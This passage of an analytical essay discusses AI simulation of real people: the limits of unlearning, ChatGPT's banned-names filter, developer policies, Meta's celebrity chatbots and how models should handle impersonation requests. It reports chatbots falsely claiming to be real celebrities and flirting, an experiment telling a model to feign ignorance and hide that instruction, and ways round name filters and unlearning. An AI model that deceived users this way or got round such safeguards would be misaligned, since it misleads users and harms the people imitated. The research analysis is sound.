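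The same thing happens with people. A standard unlearning test, RWKU, uses 200 celebrities. *LEAF-OPD* (2026) reports that gradient ascent lowered a small Llama model's score on questions about its targets from 76.9 to 68.4. The model's score on related people it was not meant to forget fell almost as much, from 87.6 to 79.8. If a developer used this method on Seligman, the model would probably also become less reliable about his colleagues.

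Newer methods do better. One in *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reduced a model's accuracy on direct questions about ten famous people to 6.1% while largely preserving what the model had learned about others. When the method was applied to 20 people with the same settings, accuracy on questions about them was 16.9%.

Real requests would also arrive one after another. Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, had a small model forget 20 celebrities in five groups of four, and tested it on the other 180 and on general facts. Under gradient ascent, its score on this retained knowledge fell from 0.497 to 0.004 after the fourth group. Their method records which patterns of activity inside the model belong to people it has already unlearned, and prevents later updates from affecting those patterns. With this addition, the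 score after all five groups was 0.485. But each request leaves less room for later ones, and the researchers warn that their method isn't certified deletion and isn't enough by itself for legal compliance.

Unlearned information can also come back. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivUn*, trained a small model on emails from the energy company Enron, which a US regulator had made public, and then asked it for people's personal details, such as email addresses. They compared 19 unlearning methods and tried to undo each one by fine-tuning the model on 50 examples. The results for two of the methods that best stopped direct leaks were:

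| Model | Details given when asked | After fine-tuning on 50 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the emails | 14.5% | 60.6% |
| Unlearned by gradient ascent | about 0.5% | about 54% |
| Unlearned by negative preference optimization | about 0.5% | about 57% |
| Never trained on the emails | 0.02% | 13.1% |

The last model presumably got some details right because an email address is often easy to guess from a name. The gap between 13% and more than 50% is good evidence that leaving data out works much better than trying to remove it later. One other method kept recovery to about 20%, but the model's score on ordinary questions about the news fell from 27 to about 8.

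The researchers targeted only a fifth of the private details for removal, but the model forgot the rest about equally well. Who had emailed whom didn't predict whose details the model would forget, so a developer couldn't easily tell in advance who else a removal request would affect.

Unlearned information can return without anyone attacking the model. Companies often compress models by rounding their weights, and rounding can cancel the small changes that unlearning made. In a test with news articles, *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) found that unlearned models kept about 13% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, but about 54% after compression. Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, tested seven unlearning methods and found none that removed the information well, kept the model useful and withstood compression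 all at once.

A model that has unlearned a fact may still reveal it when the question is asked differently. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes a model trained to forget a fictional author's genre using questions in Hindi written in Roman letters. The probability of the right answer fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001 when the question was in Roman letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when it was in ordinary Hindi script.

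In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) had two small models unlearn Elon Musk. They then described him without naming him and asked which other fact was true of the same person. One question required connecting the Hyperloop, his proposed transport system, with his company Neuralink. They used only questions the models had answered correctly before unlearning. Even with the unlearning method that best suppressed its direct answers, Qwen3-8B still got 65% right and wrote Musk's name in its reasoning 92% of the time. Llama 3 8B forgot more, but its accuracy on similar questions about other people fell from 100% to about 50% or less. With less famous targets, the model didn't write the name but still answered 60% to 90% of the questions correctly.

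Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, found a similar problem in models that process both images and text. They invented 60 people, trained models on their faces and records, and then had the models unlearn five of the people. In one case, correct answers to direct questions about the five fell from 99% to 45%, but the model's score for working out identities and relationships from several clues rose from 71% to 76%.

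These models were far smaller than the leading chatbots, so the exact figures may not carry over. A more basic limitation is that most of the tests ask about facts, and a model could lose Musk's date of birth and still write posts that sound like him. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) tested style, using models fine-tuned on literary works. Unlearning reduced the outputs' similarity to the targeted works in style and narrative voice from nearly 1.0 to between 0.25 and 0.35, but some outputs were still nearly identical to the originals in their characters or setting.

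### The names ChatGPT wouldn't say

Filters check what goes into or comes out of a model without changing its weights. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT couldn't say "David Mayer". 404 Media reported that typing the name anywhere in a prompt, even in the middle of a conversation, produced an error message and ended the chat. Asking for the name backward didn't help. The names Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza had the same effect.

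Hood's case suggests that the names were blocked because of defamation complaints. Hood, an Australian mayor, was a whistleblower, but ChatGPT falsely stated that he had gone to prison for bribery. He threatened to sue in 2023, and according to TechSpot, OpenAI eventually agreed to filter out the false claim. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* recalls that a reader noticed the block on his name about a month after the threat. Willison (2024) notes that many of the other people whose names were blocked had also complained of defamation.

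It was much less clear which David Mayer the filter was for. The forum post *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer?* links to two, David Mayer de Rothschild and a historian, and Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* mentions a militant who had used the name as an alias. Some people guessed that one of them had asked OpenAI to erase his data, but nobody confirmed this. According to ZME Science, OpenAI unblocked the name within a day, while the other five names stayed blocked.

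While it worked, the filter stopped ChatGPT from repeating the false story about Hood under his name, but also from saying that he had exposed the bribery. It also applied to every other Brian Hood, though none of them had asked for it. One user who set their name in ChatGPT to David Mayer found that ChatGPT wouldn't acknowledge it. A law student who pasted in a reading list that included an article by Zittrain would presumably have lost the whole conversation.

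These are serious drawbacks for a filter that does little to prevent simulation. A user could describe Hood without naming him, and Willison points out that the block didn't affect OpenAI's service for programmers. Anyone could have used that service to build a chatbot of Hood. A filter also protects nobody once a developer publishes the model's weights, because people can run the model without the filter.

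A more selective filter could try to work out which Brian Hood a user means, but it would sometimes guess wrong. Developers could also instruct a model to keep quiet about certain people. As a comparison in its experiments, *Cortex* (2026) gave a small model a list of ten people, including Stephen King and Confucius, and told it to "Feign Complete Ignorance" of them and never reveal the instruction. A product that did the same would deceive its users. It would be more honest for the product to say that it can't discuss the person, though users may then wonder what that person wanted to hide.

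### What general developers and fine-tuners would owe

People who fine-tune a model on one person's writings know whose work they are using, and they can usually write to that person. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on the work of each of 30 living authors, using examples that asked for an excerpt "emulating the style and voice of" the named author. Fine-tuners should therefore ask permission first, unless they have a reason like the historian's for going ahead without it. They should also leave out other people's secrets and delete the fine-tuned weights if the person withdraws consent. Deletion is easy at this stage, as it was for Daniel Dennett's replica.

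Much of the ability to imitate an author has also come from fine-tuning. In the experiment that compared AI with trained writers, expert readers preferred the human imitations until the researchers fine-tuned the model. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* also reports that the fine-tuned models won more than half of the style comparisons for 29 of the 30 authors, regardless of how much text the models had to learn from. Removing an author's books from a general model wouldn't stop someone from buying them as e-books and fine-tuning the model on them. If newer models can imitate authors equally well from a prompt alone, developers of general models will bear more responsibility, though they still won't have singled anyone out.

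A company that sells fine-tuning as a service is in between. It doesn't choose which author to imitate, but a customer who uploads one novelist's collected works with instructions to imitate her has made the purpose fairly obvious. The company could reasonably require the customer to confirm that the novelist agreed or explain why her agreement isn't necessary.

Developers of general-purpose models should keep private material out of training where they can identify it, and honor verified requests from private people in the next training run. They should be especially careful before publishing weights, because they can't apply filters or unlearning to copies that other people have. But they don't owe Seligman a model that has learned nothing about him, and they needn't retrain a model each time somebody objects.

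These lighter duties apply only if the developer isn't trying to simulate anyone in particular. If it hires writers to produce sample conversations in Stephen King's voice so that its chatbot will imitate him better, it owes King the same duties as anyone else who fine-tunes a model to imitate him, however general the rest of the model is.

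## What a claim would require of model behavior

Even if a developer is allowed to train a model that can imitate Stephen King, it still has to decide how the model should respond when a user asks for an imitation. The request is often a single line, and the model can't check whether King has agreed or whether the user will delete the answer or publish it under King's name. Developers have written rules that apply to such requests, but most concern deception, sex and private information rather than imitation itself.

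### What developers' rules allow and forbid

OpenAI used to require a product that simulated another person to have that person's explicit consent or a clear label such as "simulated" or "parody" (*usage policies*, 2023). Chatbots of historical public figures needed neither. Since a label was enough, a company could have sold a labeled chatbot of Martin Seligman without asking him.

The current rules, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), took effect on November 20 and no longer include that rule. They forbid defamation, harassment, non-consensual intimate content and impersonation, which OpenAI lists with fraud and scams. They also forbid using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". A text chatbot that openly imitates Seligman would probably comply.

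OpenAI's privacy rules may matter more to simulated people who aren't public figures. They bar users from profiling people's private or sensitive information without authorization, and from inferring sensitive attributes. A man who has a model answer as his ex-girlfriend and then asks it about her mental health arguably breaks both rules, even though he deceives nobody. He could reply that he wanted a conversation and not a profile, and the policy doesn't specify whether such a conversation counts as profiling.

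These policies govern what people do with OpenAI's models, while a separate document, the Model Spec, describes how the models should behave. OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec on October 29, 2026, around values that include faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

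In an earlier version of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI told its models to withhold private information about people even when it was available online, and drew a "hard line" against sexual deepfakes. In some worked examples that also bear on imitation, the model should refuse to help a user copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, and refuse to write a letter that plays on a neighbor's insecurities to turn him against the mayor.

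Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, applies its honesty rules to sincere assertions. Role-play that a user has set up doesn't count as lying, though Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. So Claude isn't being dishonest when it speaks as Seligman at a user's request. Any protection for Seligman has to come from other considerations in the document, such as privacy and harm to third parties, which Claude must weigh case by case. The September 2025 version of Anthropic's usage policy bars erotic chats. It also bars using Claude to convince people that they are dealing with a human, a rule that mainly protects the listener.

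Character.AI and Meta have let users create characters for other people to talk to, so imitation was part of their products. Character.AI had a rule against impersonation, and removed a chatbot of Jennifer Crecente, a murdered student, for breaking it. Yet *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality* (Bhat, 2025) describes simulated conversations with public figures as part of the site's appeal, because many users are already attached to those figures. Meta prohibited "direct impersonation" but allowed celebrity characters that it had labeled as parodies.

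### What happened on the platforms

A Meta spokesman explained that exception to Reuters, which reported in August 2025 that the company's platforms hosted dozens of flirtatious chatbots of celebrities, including Taylor Swift and Scarlett Johansson, without their permission. Users had made many of them with a Meta tool, but a Meta employee had made at least three, including two of Swift. Reuters tested the chatbots for several weeks and found that they often insisted they were the real celebrities and routinely made sexual advances. Some produced photorealistic pictures of the women in lingerie.

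The spokesman said Meta's tools shouldn't have made those pictures and blamed poor enforcement. Some of the chatbots lacked the parody label. Shortly before the article appeared, Meta deleted about a dozen of the bots, some with labels and some without.

Better enforcement would have dealt with the pictures and the missing labels, but it could have left a Swift chatbot, labeled as parody, flirting with strangers in text. That is hardly parody, since a parody makes fun of something about the person. The parody exception let Meta treat a substitute for spending time with Swift as if it were a comment on her.

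A stricter rule can also fail. OpenAI's rule for its video app, Sora, allowed users to use a living person's voice or likeness only if that person had opted in. Users made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston anyway, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025). After he complained, OpenAI issued a joint statement with him, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies about protecting voices and likenesses.

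Research done for other purposes gives some indirect evidence of how readily models will simulate real people in text. Park and colleagues had language models answer survey questions as more than a thousand real people, and Kozlovski had a chatbot play Heinrich Himmler. Park's participants had consented, so simulating them wronged nobody. But a prompt containing a stolen transcript would look much the same to a model. The model also wouldn't need the person's name, so a safeguard triggered by famous names would miss most private targets.

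A count of how often models agree to impersonate named people would prove little by itself. A better test would keep the person the same and vary the purpose, for example by asking for a parody of a senator and then for a forged endorsement from her. A model that refused both would get a perfect score on a count of refusals, even though it should have written the parody.

### Seven requests

Bukingolts (2025), in *Mimetic AI Systems*, classifies impersonations by whether the target is a public or private figure and by who sees the result (only the operator, the target, or other people). Both facts matter to the requests below, and the model often has to guess who will see the result.

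| Request | Interests at stake | Reasonable default | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A speech in a dead statesman's style | Accurate history; the wishes of the dead and their families | Write it | The user wants to pass it off as genuine, or the death is recent |
| Satire of a serving leader | Political criticism; the leader's interest in not being misquoted | Write it | Readers could take it for a real statement, or it is sexual |
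| Practice for a hard talk with one's boss | The user's need to prepare; the boss's privacy and freedom from manipulation | Play the boss from the user's description | The user looks for weaknesses to exploit or uploads private messages |
| A bot of a former partner built from chat logs | The ex-partner's confidences and wish to end contact; the user's grief | Decline to be the ex-partner, but help with the user's own situation | The ex-partner agrees |
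| Sexual role-play with a named person | That person's sexual privacy and dignity | Refuse | Reliable proof of that person's consent, where the service allows sexual content |
| A review signed by a living critic | The critic's authority and reputation; readers' trust | Write the review without the signature | The critic authorizes it, or it is an obvious parody |
| A survey answered for a named voter | Political privacy; honest data | Decline, or describe how voters in general answer | The voter has agreed to take part in a study |

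People who disagree about whether the dead have claims can mostly agree that an essay-length speech on railways in Abraham Lincoln's style hurts nobody and helps a student see how he argued. The disagreement matters more when the person's children are alive. OpenAI exempted historical figures from its 2023 rule, but in 2025 it paused Sora videos of Martin Luther King Jr. over what it called "disrespectful depictions", as SiliconANGLE (2025) reports. Robin Williams' daughter Zelda called videos of her father "disgusting". A speech that explains King's views is very different from a video that uses him for comedy, so his status as a historical figure can't decide both cases.

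Satire overrides the leader's claim for the same reasons that courts protect satire. How a model should recognize satire is still disputed. A joke may look like a false quotation until one reads the whole page, and a campaign can call any invented quotation a joke. OpenAI also bans political campaigning, so a joke that a comedian could publish might break the policy if an opponent's campaign ordered it. The model can make the joke's exaggeration obvious and leave rules about campaigns to whoever monitors accounts.

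Practicing with a simulated boss is easiest to accept for someone who thinks simulation wrongs people only through familiar harms such as deception. Someone who thinks people should decide whether others can talk to them, even through a stand-in, will see a small claim here, but a frightened employee's need to prepare surely outweighs it. Both would object if the user moved from practicing a request for a raise to asking which of the boss's insecurities to press. Their complaint would be manipulation, and the case would be comparable to the letter to the neighbor in OpenAI's example.

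People disagree more sharply about the former partner. Mainz would let a man infer what he can from his ex-girlfriend's messages and Rumbold and Wilson would not, but either way she can complain that he is misusing what she told him in confidence. A rule in OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec suggests where a model could stop. When users supply sensitive text, the model may translate or summarize it, but should not "create or infer missing parts" of disallowed content. OpenAI didn't write this rule for simulations, but the distinction is useful here. A model can summarize the woman's messages without adding to them, but to answer as her it has to supply things she didn't write.

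That still allows a divorced father to practice one difficult conversation about custody. He can describe his ex-wife's likely objections, as he would a boss's, without uploading ten years of messages. If he only wants an ex-partner to argue with, he can use an invented one. One of the popular Character.AI characters Bhat found was an ex-girlfriend who was rude but "secretly wants you back".

Almost every argument supports refusing sexual role-play with a named person who hasn't agreed. The main doubt comes from Öhman's dilemma about private fantasies. But his answer is that the wrong lies in the social practice, which fits a developer better than a lone user, because the developer is deciding whether to support the practice for millions of people. Changing the person's name doesn't remove the objection if the character keeps that person's job, street and appearance. OpenAI's models should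 also refuse sexualized immersive role-play with users aged 13 to 17, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

The argument from authority is strongest for the signed review, because a critic commits herself to a judgment by signing it. A forged signature wrongs Ruth, the newspaper columnist, even if she would have written the same review. Grammarly's use of experts' names raised a similar problem, though it involved no signatures. An unsigned review in a dry, exacting style is much harder to object to, since other critics write that way.

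The pollster and the voter are likely to disagree about whether one simulated answer matters. The pollster may want only totals and expect errors about individuals to cancel out, but simulations often err toward the stereotype, so the errors can add up. The voter can also object that others have attributed a political opinion to her. OpenAI's latest Model Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, warns the model not to treat its prediction of what a user might decide as a decision the user has already made. A voter who isn't the user deserves the same caution, especially if the pollster intends to count the prediction as her reply.

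### Refusing, labeling and the answers in between

A model has several options besides full impersonation and refusal, and they protect against different things. The differences are easiest to see by comparing a question about Ruth's opinion of a novel with a man's question about why his ex-girlfriend left.

When a model answers in the third person, it describes someone instead of simulating them. "Ruth would probably find the ending sentimental" is the model's own sentence, and the reader can ask what it is based on. This addresses the complaint that someone has made Ruth speak. It helps the ex-girlfriend much less, because "she probably stayed out of pity" exposes as much as the same confession in the first person. It also makes rehearsal less useful, because someone preparing for a meeting needs to practice hearing and answering objections, which a summary doesn't let them do.

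For writers, it works well if the model imitates a person's style without claiming to be that person. A novelist who wants dry, short-tempered criticism can get it without Ruth's name, and nobody will quote it as her opinion. But leaving out the name doesn't protect a private person whose friends can recognize her from the details. It also doesn't help a student who wants to know what Ruth in particular thinks.

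When someone uses a model to rehearse a conversation, limits on topic and length are appropriate. The model can play the user's boss in a discussion about salary but decline to guess about the boss's marriage. Ending the simulation after one meeting also keeps practice from becoming an ongoing relationship with a copy of the boss. The limits have to depend on the purpose, though, because a long historical dialogue may be harmless, while a single question about someone's sexuality may not be.

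A label saying that something is a simulation removes the deception if people see and understand it, because they then won't think that Ruth wrote the review or that Swift is flirting with them. But text loses its label as soon as someone copies only the words into an email. If a text is likely to circulate, as a fake speech might, the words themselves should make clear that it is an imitation.

Labeling a simulation as AI doesn't stop it from exposing private facts, because exposure doesn't depend on deception. If a simulation correctly reveals that a woman has lost her faith, her family learns it with or without the label. The label may make them less sure, but a suspicion is often enough to start an argument. Sexual misuse doesn't depend on deception either. A man who makes a chatbot of his coworker for sex knows it isn't her, but he is still using her likeness without her agreement. Similarly,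 OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec treats a recruiting pamphlet for the Islamic State as a violation even if the model first disclaims the pamphlet's views.

Labels may not fully protect users themselves. Bhat cites research in which people often experienced AI companions as emotionally real even though they knew the companions were artificial. Someone using a chatbot to avoid accepting a breakup already knows it is a chatbot, so a reminder gives him no new information.

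Refusal prevents the model from adding to any of these harms. It is the right response when the harm remains after every other adjustment, as with sexual role-play, or when the request depends entirely on the person's identity, as with a forged signature. For most other requests, a narrower answer protects the person nearly as well.

### The cost of refusing too much

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec counts needless refusals as violations too. If a user asks for the office phone number of Toronto's mayor, the model shouldn't refuse because the mayor is a real person. If a short, balding computer science professor asks to be roasted, the model should do it. The same reasoning applies to a student who wants to question Seligman's theory of helplessness by arguing with a simulated Seligman. If the model refused to speak as any real person, the student would lose a good exercise, even though Seligman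 might well enjoy being simulated this way.

Writers would lose more, because satire, historical novels and docudramas need invented words for real people, and finding a good line often means writing many bad ones. The model usually sees the drafts and not the finished work, so it can't judge how much the writer will fictionalize. If it refuses whenever a draft resembles someone, it will interfere mostly with drafting, when the writing is least likely to harm the person portrayed.

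Some people preparing for difficult conversations may have only a chatbot to practice with. An executive can hire a coach to play the chairman of the board, but a nurse who wants to tell her supervisor that the night shifts are making her ill may not be able to tell even her friends at work. Suppose 1,000 people ask to rehearse with a simulated boss and ten of them want to manipulate the real one. Refusing everyone would block 990 honest rehearsals, and some of the ten would use a downloadable model with no safeguards instead. Sexual role-play with a simulation of a named person is different, because that person has strong reason to refuse it even if the user would keep it private.

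Asking users to explain themselves only partly solves the problem, because the ten can lie, and a user can claim to be the target as easily as claim to have her consent. OpenAI's 2025 rules on illicit requests barred the model from asking about a user's intent to decide whether to refuse. The model can still ask what the boss is like and what the user hopes to get from the meeting, since it needs both answers to play the part. The user's answers and later questions will often reveal more than the opening request did. If the nurse's colleague starts asking which lie the supervisor would believe, the model can stop there. That protects the supervisor almost as well as refusing at the start, and the nurse can still practice.
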